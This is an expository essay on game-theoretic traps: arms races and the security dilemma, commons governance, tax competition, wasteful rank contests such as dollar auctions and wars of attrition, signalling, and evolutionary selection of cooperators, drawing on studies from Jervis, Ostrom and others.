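Two countries that arm against each other could be in any of the three games. The *security dilemma* is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) starts from this fact in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies, whatever the British intended.

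An arms race is a prisoner's dilemma if each state would still arm when its neighbour had no weapons, and a stag hunt if each would then prefer to stay unarmed. If both arming would be so terrible that even giving way is better, the race is chicken.

A British army memo from 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how easily planners can miss the difference. Britain and Russia were both considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo says that Britain would gain if it built alone and suffer if Russia did, and that if both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. It therefore recommends building, without mentioning that neither might build. It ranks T, P and S but leaves out R, and without R nobody can tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

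Outsiders can't see a government's preferences directly, but they can see some of what shapes them:

- Whether attack is easier than defence. Where armies can take territory quickly and cheaply, being the stronger side is worth more and being the weaker side is more dangerous, which pushes the payoffs towards a prisoner's dilemma.
- How badly a state would suffer if it trusted a rival and was wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, protected by the sea, could wait for an aggressor to show itself. Austria, with strong powers all round it, could not, and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. In Skyrms's stag hunt, raising the payoff for hunting alone from 0 to 2 lowers the trust threshold from 3/4 to 1/2.
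- Whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state that only wants to be left alone can buy fortifications and show what it is up to. If they don't, a frightened state and a greedy one will buy the same things.
- Whether both sides would be ruined by a war. If so, the game is chicken, and each side will try to convince the other that it won't back down.

A game of chicken can arise from the great benefits of cooperation as well as from great dangers. Jervis's example is Charles de Gaulle, who got his way in the Common Market by threatening to break it up.

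The years before 1914 fit this account well. Bismarck's short, decisive wars had persuaded European leaders that attack had the advantage. Governments reacted sharply to increases in their rivals' military budgets and looked for permanent allies, and once war seemed likely, each army wanted to move first. But trenches and machine guns in fact favoured the defence so heavily that both sides would have done better to run for their own trenches. An analyst therefore has to find out whether governments believe attack or defence has the advantage, as well as which one actually does.

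After the war most governments expected defence to dominate, and for a while the race eased. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could then protect its own waters but could not attack the other very far from home. The arrangement depended on both countries being content with what they had, and by 1941 Japan wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. In Europe, Britain treated Hitler's Germany as an insecure state that concessions might satisfy. Concessions are sensible in a stag hunt, but they were disastrous with a government that wanted conquest. Jervis picked these cases to illustrate his theory, so they are weaker evidence than a count of all arms races, but the British mistake counts against assuming that most rivals are in a stag hunt.

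Nuclear weapons changed the payoffs again. If each side can still destroy the other after being attacked, neither gains by striking first or has a military need to match every new missile. Jervis put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than 1% of its national product. The superpowers still had disputes over other countries, in which each wanted the other to yield, as in chicken.

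The superpowers could also make trusting each other less risky. Jervis recommends inspections and breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that a side that is cheated loses little and finds out soon. The reviewer who tested Demski's argument saw the same pattern in the nuclear treaties, which followed one another with inspections in between. By then much of the dispute was over how large each arsenal should be and which weapons to give up, and the two sides wanted different outcomes.

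## Traps with many parties: shared resources, tax competition and elections

Two countries in an arms race can each see what the other does and respond to it. This is much harder in a large group. In the lake example from *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, the farmers could punish one who switched off his filter by switching off their own, as a tit-for-tat player would, but their waste would hurt the farmers who still filtered as much as it hurt him.

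A running filter is a contribution to a *public good*, something people benefit from whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose each of *n* parties can contribute at a cost of *c*, and each contribution is worth *b* to every party, including the one who makes it. They are in a public goods dilemma if

*b* < *c* < *nb*.

The contributor gets back less than he pays, but the group gets more than he pays. On the lake, *b* is $1, *c* is $300 and *nb* is $1,000.

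The small amount of altruism that Nintil relies on, with people 95% selfish instead of 100%, wouldn't be enough to make a farmer on the lake filter. If he values a dollar in another farmer's pocket at 5 cents, the $999 that his filter saves the others is worth about $50 to him, and filtering costs him $299 after subtracting his own benefit. To make filtering worthwhile, he would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents each.

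A pact among some of the farmers could still leave its members better off than no pact. If *k* farms filter, each of them earns *k* − 300 dollars a month, so any 301 farms could earn more by filtering than the zero they earn on a fully polluted lake. But they would earn only $1 each, while the 699 farms outside the pact would earn $301 each.

### Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

Some goods appear only if enough people contribute. Suppose ten households want a footbridge that costs $1,000 and is worth $250 to each of them. Each household can contribute $100, so the bridge gets built only if all ten pay, and nobody gets a refund if the collection falls short. A household that expects the other nine to pay gains $150 by paying too, and one that expects even a single refusal should keep its money. This is a stag hunt with ten players. Paying is worthwhile only if the chance that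 all the others pay is above 40%, so each of them must be about 90% likely to pay.

A cheaper bridge can be harder to pay for. If it costs $600, six households are enough, and a household's $100 matters only if exactly five of the other nine pay. If those nine decide independently, each with the same probability of paying, the chance that exactly five pay is at most 26%, so nobody should contribute. Six particular households paying is an equilibrium, but each of them would rather be one of the four that cross for free, as in the game of chicken. The households need to agree on who pays as well as on whether to build.

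A contract can create a threshold where there wasn't one. Suppose the farmers' pact took effect only if all thousand signed it, and signatures were binding. Mike, the holdout in Alexander's story, would then earn nothing by staying out, instead of $999, because there would be no pact. But the other 999 would each make $699 by going ahead without him, and if he expects them to do that, he will still hold out.

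It can be hard to tell which game a real problem resembles. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, covers public goods games, threshold games and games about shared resources. If every ton of carbon does about the same damage, each country's cuts help a little regardless of what the others do. But if most of the damage comes from crossing a known tipping point, a country's cuts may matter only if enough others cut too.

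### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

A fishery or pasture is a *common-pool resource*. It is hard to keep people out, as with a public good, but whatever one user takes is gone for the others. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so the herdsmen keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin was mainly worried about population growth, but his example became a standard argument for having governments run natural resources.

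The political scientist Ostrom replied in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) that many users of such resources make their own rules and keep them for a long time. In Nepal, farmers' irrigation systems built of mud, rock and sticks supported higher yields than concrete and iron ones run by national agencies. Government takeovers often made things worse. In the 1950s and 1960s many developing countries nationalized their land and water. Villagers' own limits on use lost their legal force, and the governments had too little money and staff to enforce new ones, so in practice anyone could take what they liked.

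Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), reports that 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how much, while the other 11 had no organization at all. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government systems. Her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies to find the few that recorded enough detail, and researchers may prefer to write about villages with interesting rules, so these cases aren't a random sample. They are enough to refute the claim that ruin is inevitable, but not to estimate how often groups succeed. Ostrom herself stressed that many had failed.

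Hardin's herdsmen also differ from most of Ostrom's successful groups in that anyone can join them. The groups that organized themselves all set rules about who could use the resource, watched for violations and punished them. In the systems that lasted, the punishments typically began small and grew with repeated offences. Ostrom found no case in which users answered one betrayal by never cooperating again, although many models of repeated games rely on that threat.

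Alexander's evidence is the cod fishery off Newfoundland, which collapsed in 1992. He says the fishermen would never have restrained themselves, and that strict government quotas could have saved the fishery. Canada had set quotas since the late 1970s, but it based them on estimates of the stock that were much too high. The collapse is therefore a poor example of what happens without a government, though it shows how hard it is to manage a resource that nobody can measure well.

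### The commons in the laboratory

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested whether people could keep agreements without an outside enforcer. In each round of the basic game, eight people each divided their tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared one. If the group put *X* tokens into the shared investment, each of those tokens paid 23 − *X*/4 cents.

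The group does best with 36 tokens in the shared investment, when each token pays 14 cents. But a player who adds one more gets nearly 14 cents for it instead of 5, and most of the resulting loss falls on the other seven. In equilibrium each player puts in eight tokens, for a total of 64, and each token pays only 7 cents. The group then gets about 40% of the extra money it could have made from the shared investment.

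Ostrom summarizes the results. A negative figure means that the players would have done better to leave the shared investment alone.

| Rules | Tokens per player | Share of possible gain | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talking | 10 | 37% | |
| No talking | 25 | −3% | |
| Discussion before each round | 10 | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| Discussion before each round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines, no talking | 25 | 39%, but fines and fees wiped out the improvement | |
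| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fines and fees | |
| Group chose its own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Group rejected fines | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Players scolded the cheats without knowing who they were, and many of the cheats returned to what they had promised. Talking shouldn't help if players care only about the money, because a promise doesn't change what anyone earns by breaking it. These cheats evidently also minded breaking a promise. Talk achieved less where players had more tokens and could gain more by cheating.

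Fines without discussion were nearly useless. Players paid to fine each other far more often than theory predicts, and some fined players took revenge on those they suspected of fining them. Four of the six groups chose their own fines, and those four did best. But they may have been more cooperative to begin with, so their 93% doesn't prove that choosing their own fines made the difference.

Ostrom describes a field experiment that compared discussion with a rule imposed from outside. Villagers in Colombia who depended on local forests played a similar game about how much time to spend harvesting. In five villages the players could talk to each other, while in five others the experimenters announced a limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding it. The villagers who could talk harvested less. This is evidence against weakly enforced rules, but not much evidence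 about the large fines that would work on the lake.

### Tax competition

Governments that compete for business share a tax base as farmers share a lake. Suppose two countries each have $100 billion of company profits to tax, and $5 billion moves to the country with the lower rate for every percentage point of difference. If both charge 30%, each collects $30 billion. If one cuts its rate to 25%, it taxes $125 billion of profits and collects $31.25 billion, while the other's revenue falls to $22.5 billion. The other then does best by cutting its own rate to 22.5%. Further cuts get smaller, and both rates settle at 20%, where each country collects $20 billion and neither can gain by changing its rate alone.

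So tax rates stop falling before they reach zero. Where they settle depends on how easily profits move. If $10 billion moved for every percentage point of difference in rates, they would settle at 10%.

In practice, governments do react to each other's tax rates. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. When other countries cut their headline rates by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. Most of the fall in rates seemed to come from the removal of controls on moving capital, as the model predicts. Worldwide, the average headline rate fell from about 40% in 1980 to a little under 25% in the 2020s. But corporate tax revenue in rich countries did not fall as a share of their economies, partly because governments also closed deductions and more businesses incorporated.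 Alexander's picture of governments left with minimal taxes is therefore too bleak so far.

Competition can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to sell cars there. Once they were building cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere, and other states copied California's. A company can move its profits to a low-tax country and keep all its customers, but it can't avoid a rule about what it sells without giving up the market. The need for market access therefore protects rules about products much better than rules about working conditions or river pollution at factories.

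The global minimum tax is meant to change the payoffs of tax competition. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. If one country charges less, others can collect the difference. A government that cuts its rate to 5% mostly gives money to foreign treasuries, so it does better to collect the 15% itself, whether or not it trusts other governments. The European Union, Britain and Japan began to apply the rules in 2024, and low-tax countries such as Ireland introduced top-up taxes.

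The United States never adopted the minimum tax rules. In January 2026 the countries in the agreement exempted groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries tax their undertaxed profits abroad. These groups still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made within its borders, and they face an American minimum tax on foreign income. But the American tax depends on their average rate across all foreign countries, so a high rate in one country can offset a very low rate in another. The agreed minimum still applies to many companies, but a country without its own minimum tax can again gain by attracting American profits. Governments can also compete through grants and other subsidies.

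### Journals that can't switch alone

Alexander's scientists would use better statistical methods if everyone else did. Journals can solve a problem like this if many of them adopt the same rule at the same time, and medical journals have tried it. Researchers could once run a drug trial and leave it unpublished if the result was disappointing. A single journal that required trials to be registered in advance would have lost papers to its rivals. In September 2004 a committee of editors, including those of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that their journals would all require registration, with a deadline the following year. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of trials in the main American registry rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005.

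The committee didn't need to fine anyone, because its members published the trials that researchers most wanted to place and no member had to act first. Coordination should work this way in a stag hunt, although a journal gives up less by requiring registration than by refusing to print exciting results.

Other reforms run into parties who prefer the current system. Trueblood et al. (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, point out that some commercial publishers have had profit margins close to those of Google and Apple, and that many scientific societies use journal income to pay for conferences and travel grants. If a publisher would lose money from reform even if all its rivals reformed too, their reforming gives it no reason to follow. Better coordination among scientists might help them leave such a publisher, but it won't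 make the publisher want to change.

### Politicians: incentive or selection?

Members of Congress face a public goods dilemma over spending. Suppose a project costs $435 million, shared equally by the 435 districts, and is worth $200 million to the district that gets it. That district pays $1 million of the cost, so its representative fights for the project. If every representative wins a project like this, each district pays $435 million for something worth $200 million. Voters can then reasonably like their own representative and dislike Congress.

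Corporate subsidies are harder to classify, because an official may support them in order to win or may have won because he already supported them. We can tell the difference by looking at his last term, when he no longer needs to win. He should stop supporting subsidies if he did so only to be re-elected, but continue if he believes in them and elections removed the colleagues who didn't.

*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) used this idea to study American governors. Some states let governors run again and others don't, and several have changed their rules. Among governors with the same amount of experience, those who could run again presided over faster growth and lower taxes and spending, a difference that comes from incentive. Among governors with the same right to run again, those whom voters had already re-elected did better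 than those in their first term, which points to selection as well.

In the House of Representatives, selection seems to matter more than adaptation. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) compared districts that a party had barely won with districts that it had barely lost. The narrow winners went into the next election with a large advantage. If candidates adapted to voters, this advantage should have let the stronger party's candidates vote more as they pleased and forced their opponents to move towards them. The paper found no such shift. How a representative voted depended mainly on which party's candidate had won. The measure covers voting records as a whole, though, so it could miss a representative who never changes sides on major issues but supports a subsidy in return for a donation.

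Voters could vote out the officials who support subsidies, but they have a threshold problem too. Where the candidate with the most votes wins, someone who prefers a third candidate gains nothing by voting for her unless enough others do the same. If most people expect her to lose, they vote for whichever of the two leading candidates they dislike less, and she loses even if a majority prefers her to both.

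## Contests over rank: dollar auctions, wars of attrition and positional competition

The candidate with the most votes wins the same office whether she gets ten thousand or ten million. Much of the money, time and effort that rivals put into a contest like this cancels out, and they can't get any of it back.

### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes a contest of this kind, played as a party game. The auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing for it.

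Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) follows the bidding between two players. Suppose A has bid 20 cents and B has bid 25. If A stops, he loses 20 cents. If he bids 30 and B stops, he gains 70. So A bids 30, which puts B in the same position. Later A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. If A stops, he loses 95 cents, but if he bids $1.05 and wins, he loses only 5. Neither can profit any more, but each still seems to do better by bidding than by stopping. Shubik wrote that the two bidders often paid three to five dollars between them.

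The flaw is that A compares what he loses by stopping with what he would get if B stopped, and B may not stop. The money A has already bid is gone either way, so going from 95 cents to $1.05 costs him another 10 cents and wins him a dollar if B gives up. That is worth doing only if B is more than 10% likely to give up. Going from 20 cents to 30 requires the same odds. A plan to stop at 50 cents is therefore hard to keep, because the next bid looks as good as the last one did. But B is doing the same sum, and A has no particular reason to expect her to quit first.

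In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) worked out what happens if the players judge these odds correctly. In the most aggressive equilibrium, with bids rising by five cents, the bidder who is behind raises 90% of the time and the auctioneer takes in a dollar on average, the most any equilibrium brings in. In the least aggressive, someone bids a nickel and everybody else stays out because they expect escalation if they join. Many other equilibria lie between these two, so Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that escalation may result from rational bidders failing to coordinate on one.

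Equilibrium bidding can't easily explain the totals at Shubik's parties. Even in the most aggressive equilibrium, only about 4% of auctions would bring in more than $3. If totals of three to five dollars were common, many of the guests must have been guessing badly, although a host may also remember the highest totals better than the rest.

The auction needn't escalate if each player knows how much money the other has. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, found that when each player has $2.50, the first should open with 60 cents and the other should not bid. He worked backwards from the $2.50 limit. A player who has already bid $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to win the dollar by bidding $2.50, which nobody can top, so the other player should give up once someone reaches $1.55. A player at 60 cents would likewise pay 95 cents more to reach $1.55, so an opening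 bid of 60 cents is enough to win. O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, is "not innately a trap".

His result assumes that the players know a lot about each other and have a lot of goodwill. *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, by Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, describes later work in which escalation returns once players are unsure how strong their opponent is. In the paper's own model, which adds spite, two players with $2.50 each end up bidding $2.50 and $1.50 for the dollar if both care at least as much about the other's losses as about their own profit.

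Nintil suggests two remedies for the dollar auction. The first is to explain the game before bidding starts, which would probably work at a party but would help less once a player has bid 95 cents. The second is to bid one cent and sign an enforceable contract to outbid anyone who competes. This works very well if only one player does it, but two players with such contracts would have to keep outbidding each other, with ruinous losses.

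### Wars of attrition

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to explain why animals often settle disputes by displaying at each other until one leaves. In his model, two rivals want something worth *V*, and each loses *c* for every unit of time the contest lasts.

Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives the equilibrium by asking when a player would be indifferent between leaving now and waiting a little longer. Waiting for a short time d*t* costs *c* d*t*. If the rival quits at a rate λ, waiting also gives a chance λ d*t* of winning *V*. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

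λ = *c* / *V*.

In the equilibrium where both fight, each quits at the rate *c*/*V*. If one quit more often, the other would do better to stay, and if one quit less often, the other would do better to leave at once. The contest lasts *V*/(2*c*) on average, and both spend *c* per unit of time until it ends, so together they can expect to spend *V*, the whole value of the prize.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 and each minute costs each rival $1. Each rival has about a 1% chance of quitting in any given minute, so the average contest lasts 50 minutes. About one in seven lasts more than 100 minutes and costs the two rivals over $200 in total. Neither has made a mistake, because the expected gain from staying another minute always matched its cost.

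Some equilibria also involve no waste. If one rival will never quit, the other should leave immediately, so both need only expect the same rival to give way. The zoologist Nick Davies (1978) found that a male speckled wood butterfly already sitting in a patch of sunlight kept it after a brief spiral flight with an intruder. The males seem to follow a convention that the owner wins, though later researchers suspected that residents win because the sun has warmed them.

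If the rivals value the prize differently, the equilibrium with fighting oddly favors the one who values it less. Suppose the prize is worth 5 to one and 10 to the other, and each loses 1 per unit of time. The one who values it at 5 wins two times out of three, because each player's quitting rate has to keep the *other* player indifferent. Levin thinks it more realistic that the weaker party would leave at once, and he shows that a small chance of facing someone who never quits pushes the outcome that way. But Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that when both sides have private information, the model generally has a continuum of equilibria. In that case, the prize and the costs are not enough to predict how long a strike or a price war will last.

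People in laboratories are more cautious than Shubik's guests. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that subjects in wars of attrition systematically bid less than theory predicts. They also found the usual overbidding in auctions where everyone pays their own bid in full, so the rules of the contest matter a good deal.

### How much a contest wastes

Not every contest goes on until someone quits. Companies lobbying for a licence, for example, may each spend what they choose and then wait for a decision. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled this in 1980 as a lottery, in which a rival's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent. If a company spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, its expected gain is

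*V* · *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

An extra dollar stops being worthwhile when *VY* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1. With *n* identical rivals, each therefore spends (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*², and together they spend

(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*.

Two rivals for a $100 prize each spend $25, or $50 in total. Ten rivals each spend only $9, but their total is $90. Each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so each can expect to come out just $1 ahead.

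Tullock's contest differs from a prisoner's dilemma in several ways. The best move depends on what the rival spends, whereas on the polluted lake switching off the filter was best whatever the others did. Against a rival who spends $25, a company should also spend $25; against one who spends $50, about $21; and against one who spends $100, nothing. The prize and the number of rivals determine the waste, and doubling the prize doubles the waste. If all the rivals cut their spending in the same proportion, each has the same chance of winning as before and keeps the money it saved, but they can't rely on each other to do it. If two rivals agreed to spend $12.50 each, either could gain about $4 by secretly spending $23.

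Real people spend even more than this. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) covers the main kinds of contest that economists have tested. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reports significant overspending in 28 of 30 studies of Tullock contests. The median excess was 72% of the predicted spending, and in some studies the average subject lost money.

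In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, Lim and colleagues varied the number of rivals. Here are the results, scaled to a prize of $100.

| Rivals | Predicted total | Excess | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | 30% | $65 |
| 4 | $75 | 61% | $121 |
| 9 | $89 | 230% | $293 |

Confusion explains some of the overspending. When Sheremeta gave subjects 60 units to spend, they spent 29.3 on average, and when he gave them 40, they spent 21.0, although the prediction was 22.5 both times. Someone choosing at random would also spend more when given more. The two studies that found no overspending both set low spending limits. Chowdhury and Marini (2024) return to the same 30 experiments in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*. Earlier analysts of those experiments had found that overspending rises with the subjects' budget only up to a point.

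Some people also like winning for its own sake. At the end of one of Sheremeta's experiments, subjects could spend money to win a prize of zero, and more than 40% of them did. Those who spent more on the zero prize had also tended to spend more on the real one. All these results come from people playing for small sums that the experimenter had given them, so we shouldn't expect companies to overspend by 72%. But they are evidence against treating Tullock's formula as an upper limit on spending.

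### Positional goods and the rat race

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods that economic growth cannot make available to everyone. A country rich enough to have a car for every family still can't have a senior job for every worker or a quiet beach for everyone who wants to be alone on it. As people get richer, they bid more for the same places.

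Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, extended the idea to goods that people judge by comparison, such as houses, cars and clothes for a job interview. He argued that people spend too much on these and too little on things that others don't see, such as savings and free time. For *Is More Always Better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) surveyed students and staff at Harvard. About half said they would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 where others earned $200,000. Far fewer said they would accept shorter holidays in order to have longer ones than other people. The choices were hypothetical, but they showed the difference between income and holidays that Frank's argument depends on.

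A related trap can arise when employers can't see who is good at the job. In a 1976 paper, George Akerlof imagined an assembly line where the employer sees only how fast people work, and those who work at the same speed share equally in what they produce. If able workers chose a comfortable speed, less able ones would join them and bring down their pay. So the able workers work faster than they would like, at a speed the others can't stand. The result is what Akerlof called the rat race, in which everyone but the least able ends up working too fast.

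Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, looked for a rat race in two large American law firms. Partners share the profits, so they want to promote associates who will keep working hard after promotion. They can't observe that directly, so they rely on long hours as a sign of it. The researchers asked associates to choose between a 5% raise, 5% fewer hours at the same pay, and longer hours for a larger raise. Nearly two thirds chose fewer hours. They could presumably have gone home a little earlier already, but doing so alone would have made them look less committed than their colleagues.

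This is good evidence that the associates worked more than they wanted to. It is weaker evidence of waste, because clients were paying for those hours, and two firms are a small sample.

### The two-income trap

In *The Two-Income Trap* (2003), Elizabeth Warren, then a bankruptcy scholar, and Amelia Warren Tyagi argued that mothers' pay had gone into the bidding for houses that Alexander describes. They argued that this left families more vulnerable to losing a job, because they now needed both salaries to pay the mortgage. In the past, a mother at home could look for work if her husband lost his job.

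Sandra Black (1999), in *Do Better Schools Matter?*, compared houses on opposite sides of school catchment boundaries in Massachusetts. She found that parents paid about 2.5% more for a house if the school's test scores were 5% higher.

The bidding doesn't explain most of the squeeze, though. Warren and Tyagi compared a typical one-income family of the early 1970s with a two-income family about thirty years later. Todd Zywicki, a law professor, pointed out in 2007 that in their figures the yearly mortgage payment rose by about $3,700 after inflation, while taxes rose by about $13,000. The two-income family also paid nearly $10,000 for child care. Taxes and child care are costs of having a second job, not of bidding for a house.

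If all second jobs disappeared, every family would keep its house only if first incomes ranked the families in the same order as their joint incomes. A nurse married to a teacher would become poorer relative to a surgeon whose spouse has no paid work. A second job can also be worth having for its own sake. The competition for school places is a real rank contest, but Alexander's version of the example makes it look like the only factor.

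### Degrees as signals

Education can work like speed on Akerlof's assembly line. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree could raise pay even if it taught nothing, provided that able people found it easier to get. Suppose half of all workers are able and worth $200,000 to an employer over some period, the other half are worth $100,000, and employers can't tell them apart. A year of study costs an able student $50,000 in fees and effort and anyone else $100,000. If employers pay $200,000 to people who complete an 18-month course and $100,000 to everyone else, able people take the course and are left with $125,000 after its cost. The others would be left with $50,000, so they skip it and earn $100,000.

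Without the course, employers would pay everyone the average of $150,000, and both groups would be better off. Halving the course to nine months would not achieve this, because the less able would then find it worth taking too, and employers could no longer use it to tell the groups apart. A proportional cut, which is harmless in Tullock's contest, can therefore make a signal uninformative.

Researchers have long disputed how much of real education is signalling, and the evidence differs by level. In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) compared American workers who had barely passed the exam for a diploma with workers who had barely failed it. The diploma made little difference to earnings. An institution's name matters more among elite colleges. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) compared students who went to one of twelve elite private colleges with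 similar students who went to leading public universities. The elite colleges had little effect on average income but nearly tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. This fits Alexander's view of the competition for prestigious colleges, but it doesn't show that the students learned nothing, and most students never compete for places at these colleges.

### Recognising a rank contest

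The best test is still to ask what would happen if everyone halved their effort, as long as the effort isn't also a signal. It also helps to check whether the number of prizes is fixed. If more spending creates more good schools, families are partly paying for those schools and not just competing for places. Another clue is that when the prize grows in a rank contest, the rivals spend more but the same number of them win.

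These contests also differ in whether anyone gains what the contestants lose. In a dollar auction, the bidders' losses are the auctioneer's profit, so the money is transferred rather than destroyed. Two animals that display at each other all afternoon use up time and energy that no one gets back. When two countries build weapons only to match each other, their loss is closer to the animals'.

Sometimes the effort is useful to other people. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a method of recommending films that beat its own by at least 10%. Ødegaard and Zheng point out that a company that runs such a challenge can benefit from the work of all the contestants, including the losers. Netflix later said that it never used the final winning entry, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work, but it did use methods from an earlier round.

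Rivals may want to stop competing even when their customers would prefer them to continue. Nintil quotes a PayPal founder's account of how its staff worked 100-hour weeks to defeat a competitor, X.com, until the two companies merged in 2000. The merger ended the overwork, but also a competition that could have benefited customers.

Spectators enjoy watching athletes who have trained hard try to beat each other, so much of the effort isn't wasted. They get much less out of an arms race in equipment. At the 2009 world championships in Rome, swimmers in polyurethane suits broke 43 world records. Once every finalist had one, the suits no longer helped any of them win, and the sport's governing body banned them from the start of 2010.

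## Selection: how a trait disappears when nobody gives it up

Swimming's governing body could get rid of the suits with one rule because every swimmer could wear something else. A trait can also disappear while everyone who has it keeps it for life, if it is heritable and those who have it leave fewer offspring or copies than those who don't.

### The replicator equation

Suppose a large population consists of cooperators and defectors who never change their ways, meet at random and have offspring of their own type. If *p* is the cooperators' share of the population, their share in the next generation is

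*p*′ = *p* · *w*₁ / *w̄*,

where *w*₁ is the average number of offspring per cooperator and *w̄* is the average for the whole population. (Here *w* stands for fitness, not for the chance of another round.) This is the replicator equation in its generation-by-generation form. A type that does worse than average shrinks as a share of the population, and a type that does better grows.

In an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs of the game are numbers of offspring. Let T be 5, R be 3, P be 1 and S be 0, and start with 90% cooperators. Then

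- a cooperator leaves 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 offspring on average;
- a defector leaves 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6;
- the whole population averages 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89.

The next generation therefore has 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84%, cooperators. Their share then falls to 75%, 63%, 48%, 31%, 16% and 5%, and is below 1% in the eighth generation. By then the average number of offspring has dropped from 2.89 to just over 1.

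How fast cooperators disappear depends on how much the game matters to survival. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a base fitness, which everyone has before playing. If everyone left 100 offspring in addition to those from the game, cooperators would still head towards zero, but they would take about 130 generations, instead of four, to fall to half the population.

Nobody in this calculation compares options or forms beliefs about the others, so the remedies for a strategic trap may not work here. Suppose that in the fourth generation, when 48% cooperate, a preacher converts enough defectors to bring cooperation back to 90%, and that the converts' children follow their parents. Four generations later, cooperation has fallen to 48% again. Converting everyone would work only until a defector arrived from elsewhere or arose by mutation. If one member in a thousand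 defects, defectors make up nearly half the population 13 generations later.

Selection doesn't always remove the trait completely. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price described a population of hawks, which fight over food, and doves, which retreat from hawks and share with each other. This is the game of chicken with offspring as payoffs. If the food adds 4 to a bird's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, hawks spread while they are rare but injure each other too often once they are common, so they settle at 40% of the population. Each bird then gains 1.2 on average, while a population of only doves would gain 2 each.

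### When selection is too weak to matter

Price also found the equation that separates selection from change within the parties themselves. Its usual form, which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives from the one applied earlier to the garment makers, is

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

Here *z* is the trait, Δ*z̄* is the change in its average and *w* is fitness. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is negative if individuals with more of the trait leave fewer offspring. The last term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

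Let *z* be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.7 − 4.6) = −0.171. Offspring are exact copies, so the last term is zero. Dividing the covariance by 2.89 gives −0.059, the same fall of about six percentage points as before.

The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the average effect of one more unit of the trait on fitness. Selection is therefore weak if the parties hardly differ or if the trait hardly affects survival. For a trait that is either present or absent, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half the population has the trait and about 0.001 when all but one in a thousand do. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) mentions a proposal to keep variance low as a safety measure. Engineers would encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that a single copying error scrambled the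 entire set of instructions. The machines could multiply, but hardly any inherited differences could arise among them for selection to act on.

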